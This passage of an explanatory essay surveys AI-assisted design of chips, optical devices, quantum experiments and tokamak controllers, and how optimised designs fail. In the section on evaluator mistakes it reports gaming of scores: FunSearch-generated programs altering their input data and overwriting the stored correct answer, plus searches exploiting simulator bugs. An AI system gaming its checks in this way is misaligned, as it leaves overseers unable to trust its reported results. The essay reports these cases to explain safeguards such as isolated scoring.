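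ArchAgent wrote new policies as code, with both new mechanisms and new settings for old ones, and a simulator scored them by how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle. On recorded activity from Google's data centres, with several processor cores sharing a cache, the best policy's speedup was 5.3% better than the best earlier policy's. That search took two days. On a set of single-core programs that architects had studied heavily since 2006, the search took 18 days and the improvement was 0.9%. The researchers note that the previous best policy had improved on its predecessor by a similar margin, and estimate that their system developed policies three to five times as fast as people had developed the earlier ones.

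People chose the problem, the simulator and the test programs for the two-day search, although the team describes it as free of human intervention. The team also broadly followed the rules of an existing design competition. Agentic Architect depends on people in the same way.

The results are good evidence for the performance claim because specialists had competed on the same problem with similar rules. The smaller gain is arguably more impressive, since so many people had already looked for improvements there. Both results come from simulation, though, and one of the team's searches exploited a flaw in the simulator. Nobody has put these policies in a chip, and an engineer doing so would also have to check their effect on area, power and timing.

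### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, is the most prominent example of AI-assisted design that has been manufactured. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI describes the development programme as probably the fastest for advanced high-performance chips, and gives part of the credit to its own language models.

Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip conference, dates the first RTL code for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip to February 2025 and tape-out to November 2025, nine months later. The first chips arrived in May 2026. Counting from earlier starting points gives longer times. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who examined the chip at OpenAI's invitation, count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) gives just under 20 months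 from the initial architecture to the first chip. The June announcement also says "from design to production in nine months", but OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in August.

People appear to have designed the architecture, as OpenAI has never said otherwise. Its team averaged fewer than 100 people and was responsible for the main computing units, the memory system and the network that connects them. Broadcom worked mainly on the physical design and manufacturing, and Celestica on the boards and racks.

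The models helped most with the code. The engineers wrote more than half of the chip's core in XLS, an open-source system that takes code more like ordinary programming and converts it into Verilog. They could ask a model to analyse, change or write part of the design, and then test the result. Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* cites Chris Leary, an OpenAI engineer, as saying AI was much better at things that resembled software. AI contributed far less to the physical design, which still depended heavily on Broadcom and human engineers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which of its internal models did which tasks.

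Fast feedback also helped. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the team simulated workloads, measured the effect on the circuits and changed the code in a continuous cycle. The team made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL code.

### How much the models saved

The clearest gains were in arithmetic circuits. OpenAI reported that the models' versions improved on its engineers' versions by 56% for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, 21% for one that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers, and 10% for one that keeps running totals. These figures measure power, performance and area, so the first doesn't necessarily mean that the multiplier is 56% smaller.

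The savings shrink as the units get larger. At the conference, OpenAI said the models had reduced the area of the matrix unit by 10% and that of the SIMD unit, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, by 8%. In a later post, OpenAI estimates savings of about 10% for the matrix unit and 13% for the vector unit, probably another name for the SIMD unit. The later figures count only standard cells, the small building blocks of logic. If the matrix unit took up 30% of a chip, making it 10% smaller would free 3% of the chip. That can still be valuable, and the team says the savings made room for some circuitry that otherwise wouldn't have fitted.

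Examples in the later post include a multiplier redesigned to use about 15% less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two, and an adder redesigned to use about 15% less area and take the same time as before. Nvidia had already used reinforcement learning to design similar circuits. In 2022 it reported that its newest graphics chips contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed arithmetic circuits, and that its best AI-designed adder was 25% smaller than an equally fast one from a commercial tool.

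Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas* reports OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that human experts confirmed the improvements but would have needed about a month to find them. This supports the claim that AI saves effort and counts against the claim that it is necessary. Saving effort can still produce a better chip, because a team with a nine-month schedule can't spend a month on every circuit.

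It is harder to tell how much AI contributed to the nine-month schedule. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that the usual time is 18 months to two years (*‘This is how AI should be used’*). But he also mentioned "pragmatic trade-offs", such as avoiding stacked chips and built-in optical connections, and repeatedly stressed the importance of talented engineers. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison. A revised version of Jalapeño reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the original, which suggests the original left considerable room for improvement.

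The finished chip's speed is also a poor measure of the AI's contribution. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as comparable Nvidia systems. OpenAI attributes the lead mainly to an architecture that keeps data close to where the chip uses it. People designed that architecture, and a 10% smaller matrix unit can explain only a small part of the difference.

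AI also wrote software for the chip. In one test, according to Infobae, it raised the performance of an important routine from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours. The starting code probably worked but nobody had tuned it, so the nearly 290-fold increase is less impressive than it sounds. Code by human experts is a fairer baseline, and OpenAI says that the AI's versions of selected routines ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' code.

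For sign-off, the team used standard software from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. Ho said that there is "no real alternative today".

OpenAI has since reported gains of up to 14% in power, performance and area on circuits for AMD's next top graphics chip, and gains below 10% on blocks of its next processor. OpenAI's model rewrote the RTL code and used Synopsys tools to check that each new version behaved like the old one. AMD has already sent some of the changes to a factory. These gains are better evidence than the Jalapeño figures in one respect, because AMD's engineers had been improving such circuits for many years. But 14% is the best result, not the average, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI didn't say whether it used a specially adapted model.

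### From a specification to a processor

OpenAI also tested whether its models could design a complete processor, though a very small one. The tests used two open-source designs, PicoRV32 and Ibex, which are simple processors for embedded devices. In one task, the models had to make the existing code faster. In the other, they had to work out the internal structure themselves from written requirements.

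Speed here means

instructions per second = instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second.

If a change lets a processor complete 20% more instructions per cycle but slows its clock by 25%, the processor becomes 10% slower, since 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. A design scored zero if it failed a simulation check or took up more than 16 times the original area.

All five models did better when they started from the requirements. OpenAI points out that the written requirements let the models leave out features of the original processors, such as extra instructions, that did little for the test programs. This could explain the improvement without any talent for architecture. The area limit was also extremely generous, since no manufacturer would accept a processor 16 times as large for a modest gain in speed. A score of 1 meant the fastest design seen in the tests, so the scores rank the models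 but don't show how they compare with good engineers.

In 2023 researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that a program had designed a complete 32-bit processor in under five hours, working from examples of correct inputs and outputs. A factory made the chip, and it ran Linux about as fast as an Intel 486SX from 1991, which put it about thirty years behind the best human designs. Because the program needed examples of correct behaviour, people had in effect already specified what the processor should do.

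In late August 2026, Architect Labs claimed to have the industry's first chip developed almost entirely by AI. According to the company's account in Tom's Hardware, two human architects wrote the specification for Redwood, an accelerator for AI models. The AI system then designed the logic, wrote and verified the RTL code, and produced the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The whole job took less than two weeks. The system also helped with drivers and other software. The company says the system can also explore architectures, but hasn't explained how.

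If the account is accurate, the AI did a much larger share of the work on Redwood than on Jalapeño. But Redwood so far runs on an FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip that Thompson used for his tone detector, and has not been manufactured as its own chip. On the FPGA, it can run AI models with more than a billion adjustable numbers, which is good evidence that most of its logic works. This provides little evidence about the physical design, because the FPGA's maker has already placed the transistors and wires.

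The claim that Redwood does 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano is weaker still. The Nvidia product is on sale, so anyone can measure its power use, but the Redwood figure is a projection for a version that Samsung could make with an 8-nanometre process. The projection may be right, but to confirm it the company would have to complete the physical design, pay for fabrication and let outsiders run the same models on both chips. It would also help to know how many errors people found in the AI's code and how much of the two weeks they spent correcting it.

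## Do people come to understand these designs, and does it matter?

Engineers can at least read the code a language model writes for a chip, but they can't read a radio chip whose metal looks like a QR code. Even the researchers behind such chips say they can't explain them. But people can understand a device in some ways and not in others, so it helps to ask which kind of understanding is missing.

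### Three kinds of understanding

Anyone who has studied physics knows the laws of gravity and motion that govern a pendulum clock. A clockmaker can also predict how the clock will respond to a change, for example that raising the weight on the pendulum will make it run faster. Someone who knows that the time of a swing grows with the square root of the pendulum's length can apply that principle to new designs, such as a church tower clock whose pendulum is four times as long and so takes twice as long to swing.

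People can have some of this understanding without the rest. Clockmakers regulated pendulum clocks for about thirty years before Newton published his laws of motion.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) borrows a test of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's typical consequences without exact calculation. In the paper's hypothetical example, a computer discovers the best battery material yet. The material could transform batteries, but chemists wouldn't understand it unless they could apply the underlying principles to other materials without a computer.

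By this standard, an engineer who has to run a simulator to learn the effect of every change doesn't understand the design. The simulator's predictions may still be all the engineer needs.

### Sengupta's remark

The Engineer quotes Sengupta on the radio chips his group designed with a neural network: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

People do understand the physics of these chips. Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, apply to them as they do to any aerial, and allow some predictions without a simulator. Doubling every dimension of one of the metal structures would make it do at 30 gigahertz what it did at 60, apart from differences in how much of the signal the metal absorbs. The structure will also pass a signal equally well in both directions, however strange it looks.

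Predicting the effect of other changes is harder. A conventional filter made from a coil and a capacitor has a resonant frequency of

$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}},$$

where L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitance. Doubling L lowers the frequency by 29%, and an engineer can work that out on paper. Nobody has a comparable formula for a layout of 625 pixels. A simulator can calculate what happens when one pixel changes, but the answer says little about the next pixel. Sengupta's remark is therefore right in the sense that the layout offers no short explanation, at least so far, and no principle that an engineer could use to draw another one.

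The Engineer gives a weaker reason, that nobody can understand the complexity of a chip with more possible configurations than the universe has atoms. But an engineer can understand one layout without understanding the others, just as a chess player can explain a game without considering every possible game.

Princeton University (2025) describes the group's designs as arranged in ways that "defy intuition", which is a weaker claim, because a design can surprise experts and still have an explanation they would accept. Gruet gives a possible example from Chenna's work, an amplifier whose stages each look wrong by textbook standards but perform very well together. The stages may compensate for one another, which an engineer who studied them one at a time would miss.

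### Removing parts

Engineers can study how a design works by disabling a part and measuring what is lost, as Thompson did with the cells of his tone detector. This can mislead when parts interact. If a lamp hangs from two chains and either could hold it alone, removing one chain at a time suggests that neither matters. If the lamp needs both chains, removing either one makes it fall, so each appears to hold the lamp's whole weight.

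Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics*, divided the credit more carefully. They studied an inverse-designed device that separates light at 1,310 nanometres from light at 1,550. They trained a surrogate model on 2,200 devices of this kind, then used a technique called integrated gradients. It gradually turns a baseline layout into the finished one and adds up each pixel's effect on the predicted performance along the way:

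$$\text{credit}_i = (\rho_i - \rho_{0,i})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\rho_0 + \alpha(\rho - \rho_0)\big)}{\partial \rho_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the baseline, $\rho$ is the finished layout, $F$ is the surrogate's prediction, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 as one layout turns into the other. The credits add up to the total change in the prediction. If the lamp needs both chains, each gets half the credit.

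Large parts of the device got almost no credit. The important pixels were mostly around the hub where the light divides, at sharp curves, and where the width changes suddenly. Optical engineers already knew that such features strongly affect light.

To test the map, the researchers filled in tiny gaps in three regions it marked as important and one it marked as unimportant. Each edit covered the same area, and they built a device with each one. In the worst case, an edit to an important region removed 57% of the light at 1,550 nanometres that the unedited device had delivered. The edit to the unimportant region removed 7%. (The researchers call this an 11-fold difference because they measure losses in decibels.)

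The map was less reliable elsewhere. Another important region lost 25% at 1,310 nanometres but only 6% at 1,550. The third lost 42% at 1,550, though the simulator had predicted 8%. Still, a factory can use a map like this to find where small errors will do the most damage. It helps engineers predict the effect of changes, but not work out how to design a different splitter.

### Finding a simpler description

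Putting a design in another form may help people understand it when they can't make sense of it as a grid of pixels. Zhou and Sengupta used a language model to try to turn radio layouts into circuit diagrams, and physicists understood path identity only after reducing MELVIN's designs to a simple case.

Lalanne and Miller (2026), in *The hidden dimension in nanophotonics design*, argue that optical engineers should try more often to understand why a design works, instead of accepting it because its simulated performance is good. Simulating an optical device can involve billions of unknowns, but its behaviour often depends on only a few quantities, and they think engineers should look for those.

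One example is a cavity that traps light in a thin slab full of holes. In 2003 researchers reported that moving two holes at the ends of the cavity made it hold light ten times as long. They attributed the improvement to the light's pattern fading out more gently at the edges. Lalanne and Miller object that this gentle fading occurs in every cavity that holds light well, so it doesn't reveal the cause.

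In 2004, Lalanne and two colleagues published another explanation, which treats the cavity as two mirrors facing each other. Light in the improved cavity travels about half as fast, so it hits the mirrors half as often and stays about twice as long. The moved holes also smooth the light's passage into the mirrors, so less escapes at each bounce. This second effect would have to account for the remaining factor of five. Engineers can use both effects in other devices, such as ring-shaped cavities and thin beams.

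### Asking for a rule instead of a design

Researchers can also ask the computer for a program that solves a whole family of problems. Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, call this meta-design. They illustrate it with a short program that draws a polygon with N sides by drawing a line, turning left by 360/N degrees, and repeating this N times. Anyone who reads the program can see how to draw one with any number of sides.

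The researchers wanted programs that describe quantum-optics experiments in which crystals feed pairs of photons into different paths. Calculating the state that an experiment produces is fairly easy, but finding an experiment that produces a given state is hard. So they wrote software to generate random programs, each describing experiments of three sizes, and to calculate the three resulting states. This gave them 56 million examples, which they used to train a language model to write a program when given three states. Other researchers had already trained a model to integrate functions in a similar way, using examples made by differentiating random functions.

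Arlt and colleagues tested the model on 20 families of states that interest physicists. For each family, they gave it the states for four, six and eight photons and collected between 800 and 2,500 attempts.

| Result of the best program | Families |
|---|---|
| Correct for the three given sizes and the larger sizes tested | 6 |
| Correct for the three given sizes, then different from the intended pattern | 6 |
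| Wrong for at least one of the given sizes | 8 |

The model solved six families, and people already knew rules for four of them. The other two were among the 16 families without a known rule, some of which may have no solution with the available parts.

In one of the newly solved families, each photon can be in mode x or mode y, and two neighbouring photons are never both in y. The four-photon state combines five patterns, the six-photon state eight, and the eight-photon state thirteen, which are consecutive Fibonacci numbers. As the experiments grow, searching for each one separately soon takes too much computation, but the program only has to repeat its loop more times. Physicists can also see from the lines inside the loop which crystals to add for a larger experiment.

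The six near misses are unsurprising, because three examples can fit more than one pattern. The sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the gap grows by one each time. One of the near-miss programs also added crystals that contributed nothing to the state, so readable code can still be cluttered or wrong. The researchers checked even the six successes at only two sizes beyond the examples. They have good reason to expect the patterns to continue, but a proof would be better.

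*Meta-designing quantum experiments with language models* appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. In the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026), Krenn says that earlier AI designs often took days or weeks to understand, "if we understood them at all". Gragera Garcés reports in *Meta-design* (2026) that nobody has built the new experiments yet. The model can't check its own answers, so the researchers have to simulate each experiment.

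The programs give physicists a principle that transfers to larger members of the same family. It is less clear whether they also explain why the principle works. Under De Regt and Dieks's test, a physicist who had read the program would have to roughly predict, without calculating, what would happen if one crystal were missing. Arlt and colleagues tested the programs but not the people reading them. A simple experiment would be to give some physicists the program and others only the three set-ups, then ask both groups to draw the ten-photon version.

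### When a simple design did better

Understanding can also lead to a better device. Lalanne and Miller describe a surface for augmented-reality glasses that should scatter one colour of light arriving from the display at many angles and let almost all other light through. Researchers first used topology optimisation to design a pixelated metasurface, a thin layer patterned on a scale smaller than the wavelength of light. It scattered a band of frequencies just one-thirtieth as wide as the central frequency, or about 18 nanometres for green light, but it worked only for light arriving within 12 degrees of the intended direction.

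The researchers then tried a much simpler structure with only two adjustable parameters. It was inspired by the physics of moiré patterns, which appear when two grids overlap. With the same bandwidth, it worked across ±45 degrees instead of ±12.

At first the simple design scattered too much of the other light, and it scored worse than the pixelated one on the measure used for optimisation. The researchers recognised that the unwanted scattering was similar to reflections between two parallel surfaces, so they added a thin anti-reflection coating, like the one on many spectacles. Lalanne and Miller report that the coated design outperformed the optimised ones on every measure.

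This is their own result, since Miller helped design the surface, and the article cites the work as "In Preparation (2025)". The comparison also wasn't quite even, because the optimised designs had no coating. Like the four-armed antennas in NASA's first search, they came from a design space that didn't contain the best answer. A fair comparison would let the program add a coating and start from several different patterns.

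Even if the program won, the example would support Lalanne and Miller's main point. People thought of adding the coating because they understood the reflections, and a search guided only by the original score would have discarded the simple design before anyone could improve it. Lalanne and Miller still want engineers to use automated design, and they expect people and computers together to do better than either alone, "at least for a few years".

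### Things that worked without an explanation

People have long relied on things they could not explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show until 1971 that the drug stops the body from making prostaglandins. These substances contribute to pain and protect the stomach, which explains why aspirin relieves headaches and can cause bleeding. Doctors had already learned about both effects from their patients.

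Knowing the mechanism didn't remove the need for tests. Chemists used that knowledge to develop painkillers meant to be gentler on the stomach. One of them, Vioxx, went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The bicycle is closer to Sengupta's chips. A bicycle rolling without a rider can keep itself upright by steering into a fall. For a long time the usual explanations were that the spinning front wheel acts as a gyroscope, or that it trails behind the steering axis like the wheel of a shopping trolley. In 2011, when people had been riding modern bicycles for more than a century, Dutch and American engineers built one with neither effect. It still balanced itself, as the equations of motion, which date back to 1899, had predicted. They found that several features of a bicycle work together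 in complicated ways, and they had no simple rule to replace the old explanations.

Both examples show that people can use something successfully without a short explanation of how it works. But people remember the unexplained inventions that worked out well. Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 as a sedative that seemed remarkably safe, and about 10,000 children were born with malformations after their mothers took it. Researchers didn't identify the protein responsible until 2010, but better tests could have revealed the danger decades earlier without that knowledge.

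People could also learn about aspirin and bicycles from their many users. A new chip has no such history, but its manufacturer can make up for that if it can measure every copy. Measurement isn't enough for the foundation of a floating wind turbine, which has to survive storms that may not come for decades.

### Repair, accidents and new conditions

Understanding is more useful when something goes wrong. If a conventional filter's frequency is too low, an engineer knows to shorten the coil. Park and colleagues write that when an inverse-designed optical device performs badly, designers often either optimise the whole device again or try makeshift edits. A new search may take only minutes with a fast surrogate, but manufacturing the new chip can take months. Nobody can replace a bridge whenever its maintenance crew finds a crack, so the crew needs to know which members carry the load. They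 can find out from the original simulation if someone has kept it in a form that still runs.

Unlike designers, accident investigators start with a failure and must find its cause. Suppose a device with 400 interacting cells has failed because two of them were faulty. Simulating every possible pair at one minute each would take 55 days. A sensitivity map might be enough to show investigators which cells matter most, so that they could begin with those. But they would also have to consider causes that the simulator leaves out, such as corrosion, and a map based on the same simulator can't help with those.

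People who understand a design also know which tests it needs. If temperature, voltage, humidity, vibration and age might all affect a device, testing ten levels of each in every combination takes 100,000 tests. If a reliable theory shows that only temperature and voltage matter, 100 are enough. Without a theory, engineers have to guess which combinations to skip, and they may skip the one that causes trouble. Thompson's circuit began to fail when he opened the laboratory windows, and nobody would have known from its wiring how cold the room could get before the circuit failed.

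### Losing the skill

People may also lose the ability to understand designs if they stop making them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the general problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983, using the example of industrial plant operators. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch for faults and step in when something unusual happens. But watching a machine that rarely fails is dull, and people are bad at it. Their skills also fade without practice, and they need those skills most in emergencies. Bainbridge pointed out that operators of early automated plants had learned by running plants by hand, and later operators might not have that experience.

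There is some evidence from medicine that people can lose skill when they use AI. A 2025 study covered doctors at four Polish centres who had been using AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. Before AI was introduced, they found a precancerous growth in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of the examinations they did without AI. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

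Designers, unlike plant operators, usually have time to think. Still, engineers learn to recognise a bad design partly by producing ordinary ones. Sengupta told The Engineer that tools should take over the more "mundane, utilitarian work" and leave people free to invent. That would be welcome, but beginners often learn the trade from this work. Hashemi expects that radio-chip design will one day need far fewer people, so there may be fewer experts to teach it.

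*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) extends the concern to whole fields. A scientific community could keep gaining knowledge while gradually losing the ability to understand or challenge it, because understanding doesn't last unless people pass it on.

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Chips have kept improving even though engineers no longer lay out whole processors by hand. It would be much worse to lose the ability to write a sensible specification, notice what a simulator leaves out or recognise an implausible result. No tool can yet do all of this, and people need some design experience to do it well.

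Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, design teams could occasionally design a component themselves before seeing the program's version. This would take time from other projects but keep their skills in use.

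## How do automatically produced designs go wrong?

Design teams risk losing the skills they need to spot a bad design with a good score. A bad design can score well because the score leaves out a requirement, the evaluator has a bug, the simulator inaccurately predicts how the device will behave when built, or the tests cover too few conditions. Even without these faults, random errors in the scores make the top-scoring design in a large search look better than it is.

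### A requirement that nobody wrote down

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. The plasma is unstable and can damage the vessel if it touches the wall. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller developed by DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. Engineers usually use separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, but this one was a single neural network that read 92 sensor values and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It learned in a simulator, where its score depended mainly on how closely the plasma matched the requested position, shape and current.

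An early version kept the real plasma stable for two seconds, which the Swiss physicists had doubted was possible. But it relied on coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, one of the DeepMind researchers, told the podcast TalkRL in 2023 that a human engineer would never have used the coils this way. The physicists asked the team not to do it again because they feared something would eventually break.

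The search had worked correctly, but the score included no penalty for straining the machine because the people who wrote it, unlike the physicists, didn't know about the strain. The team added the missing rule and trained a new controller, which held the plasma in a different way. Dharna and colleagues write that the team took the coils away from the controller, while Riedmiller says the rule was not to use them "in that way". Most of the controllers in the 2022 paper command all 19 coils, which fits Riedmiller's account better.

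The remedy is to write down such rules before the search begins. The people who maintain a machine are often the best ones to ask about them. If a rule enters the score as a penalty, the penalty has to be larger than what the search can gain by breaking the rule. If breaking a limit gains 5 points elsewhere and the penalty is 3 points, the search will break the limit. Degrave and colleagues set limits on quantities such as coil current, and ended a simulated run with a large penalty whenever the controller exceeded one.

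Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, combine several goals so that the worst result counts most. If each goal has a score $x_i$ between 0 and 1 and all goals are equally important, the total is

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i e^{\alpha x_i}}.$$

For example, a controller might score 0.9 for the plasma's shape and 0.3 for keeping the coil currents low. When α is 0, the combined score is the plain average, 0.6. When α is −5, it is only 0.33, so a high score for shape can't make up for a low score for the coil currents.

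Adding a rule can reduce performance, as manufacturing limits can in optics. The coils that strained the machine may have held the plasma best, but the physicists would still have been right to give them up.

A rule also protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of. Degrave and colleagues warn that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly escapes control. For machines that can't tolerate disruptions, they recommend a simple backup controller or an automatic cut-off.

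### Mistakes in the evaluator

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 surprising results from evolutionary algorithms, including some that exploited bugs. In one case, the computer artist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in simulated water. Some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. This worked because the simulator calculated motion in small time steps, using a simple method that was accurate enough for slow movements but added energy to fast ones.

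An object swinging on a spring shows how this happens. At each step, the simplest method of this kind multiplies the object's energy by

$$1 + (\omega h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the length of the step in seconds and $\omega$ is the rate of swinging in radians per second. With 100 steps per second, an object that swings once every six seconds gains about 1% more energy in a second, which nobody would notice. For an object that swings almost five times a second ($\omega = 30$), the energy grows by a factor of about 5,500. A search that rewards speed will favour creatures that twitch.

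Engineers can catch this kind of error by changing the simulator's time step. If they halve it, the factor of 5,500 falls to 86, although a real object's energy can't depend on the time step. A second simulator is a stronger check if other people wrote it and it uses a different method, because it is unlikely to have the same bug. Running it only on the final candidates takes little computing time, but by then the search may have spent weeks on designs that exploit the bug.

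Surrogate models can have similar faults. Dharna and colleagues recount how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a model to imitate part of the computer game *Doom*, then trained a controller to dodge fireballs inside the model. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing. In Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper, one such controller survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, about as long as one that moved at random. The researchers then made the model less predictable, which made its quirks harder to exploit. Average survival time fell to 918 steps in the model but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

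When the candidates are programs, they may also be able to interfere with the scoring. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that some of its programs altered the data they were supposed to work on, or returned unusual kinds of answer that the scorer mishandled. FunSearch also found where the computer stored the correct answer and changed it to make the test easier to pass. These problems don't cast doubt on the 512-card collection, because anyone can check the cards without FunSearch's scorer.

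It is safer to run each candidate in isolation and let it pass only its answer to a separate scorer, but this slows the search. If isolation adds a tenth of a second to each test, a million tests take about 28 hours longer on one machine.

### When the built device falls short

Even a simulator without bugs leaves things out, and factories never make a device exactly as drawn. One of the edited wavelength splitters that Park, Kim and colleagues built lost 42% of the light at 1,550 nanometres instead of the predicted 8%. At the measured loss, less than half a per cent of the light would remain after ten components in a row, compared with 43% at the predicted loss. MatterGen's test material came closer to its target, with a resistance to squeezing about 15% below the value its developers had requested.

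In optics, very small manufacturing errors can matter. If the silicon in a ring-shaped filter is 1 nanometre too wide, the filter's wavelength shifts by about 1 nanometre. Telecommunications channels are often only 0.8 nanometres apart, so the filter may pick out the wrong one.

Robust optimisation looks for a design that works despite a range of likely errors. If $F(x,\delta)$ is the performance of design $x$ when the manufacturing error is $\delta$, engineers can look for the design with the best worst case:

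$$\max_x \min_\delta F(x,\delta).$$

NASA's antenna team searched this way. Engineers can also maximise average performance over the likely errors, which gives less weight to a rare bad case.

Either approach can mean giving up some performance. For example, one optical design might pass $95 - e^2$ per cent of the light when its edges are $e$ nanometres out of place, while another passes $90 - 0.2e^2$ per cent. With no error, the first is better by five points. If the typical error is 5 nanometres, the first averages 70% and the second 85%. But if the factory keeps the typical error to 2 nanometres, the first is better, by 91% to 89%. Engineers therefore need to measure the factory's errors before they decide how much performance to give up.

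Robust optimisation also takes more computing. If ten things can each be slightly too high or too low, each candidate has 1,024 combinations to simulate. Trying random combinations, as the tokamak team did, needs fewer simulations. At the start of each simulated run, Degrave and colleagues drew new values for the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and distribution of current from ranges based on earlier experiments. They didn't give these values to the controller, so it had to learn to cope with all of them. They also added realistic sensor noise and delays, and penalised states that the simulator was known to model badly.

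One of those penalties dealt with a fault in the real power supplies, which could get stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction. The team penalized the controller for currents near zero, and it learned to raise the voltage and move the current through zero quickly.

In a test of the basic manoeuvres on the real machine, the plasma's boundary was typically 0.75 centimetres from its target, well within the team's aim of 2 centimetres, though the method for locating the boundary is accurate only to about a centimetre. So a controller trained in a simulator can work on a complicated machine without further training, at least if experts know where the simulator is unreliable.

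Some small errors persisted. Degrave and colleagues thought a controller with a memory might remove them but might also adapt too closely to the simulator and do worse on the real machine. Tracey and colleagues instead gave the controller direct measurements of its current and accumulated errors. This and other changes improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation, and experiments on the tokamak supported the results. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise control of the same machine with another kind of neural network, but still lists routine use as future work.

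### Designs that suit only the test

A design can work perfectly in every test and fail under other conditions, as Thompson's tone detector did when the laboratory became too cold. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a stranger case in 2002, which Dharna and colleagues also describe. They tried to evolve a circuit that would produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal without capacitors, which normally help set the frequency. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly.

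The algorithm had evolved a radio receiver that used the metal tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Each test lasted only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time for the circuit to score well. The circuit might have produced nothing useful with the computers switched off.

The score was also flawed because it rewarded amplifying any signal, even noise. Correcting it might not have been enough, because if the same computers are running during every test, the scores can't show whether a circuit needs them.

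The remedy is to vary the conditions during the search, as Thompson proposed. Here, engineers could test circuits in different rooms and inside a metal box that blocks radio waves. Testing every candidate under ten conditions takes ten times as long, or leaves time for only a tenth as many candidates. It may also eliminate the best design for a device that will always operate at one temperature in one laboratory. Engineers should keep at least one condition out of the search and use it only to test the finished design. For example, if the search used ten circuit boards, an eleventh would test the finished design better than any of those ten.

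### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing the highest of several imperfect scores favours designs with lucky errors, as with the 4,000 radio layouts. This happens even with three options. If all three are really worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85, so anyone who believes it will usually be disappointed. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it can be substantial.

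The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's figures because of an error in their simulation, but this pattern still held.

In a design search, the candidates usually differ in quality. Suppose each score is $s = q + e$, where $q$ is the design's true quality and $e$ is the evaluator's error. Let the two be independent, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is 4.58. The average quality of a design with a score of $s$ is

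$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s,$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. Here they are equal, so the winner's true quality is on average only half its score.

| Candidates | Standard deviation of the error | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
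| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

Searching a million candidates instead of a thousand produces a better design, but it also increases the design's shortfall from its predicted performance by half. Halving the evaluator's errors improves the design and cuts that shortfall by more than two-thirds.

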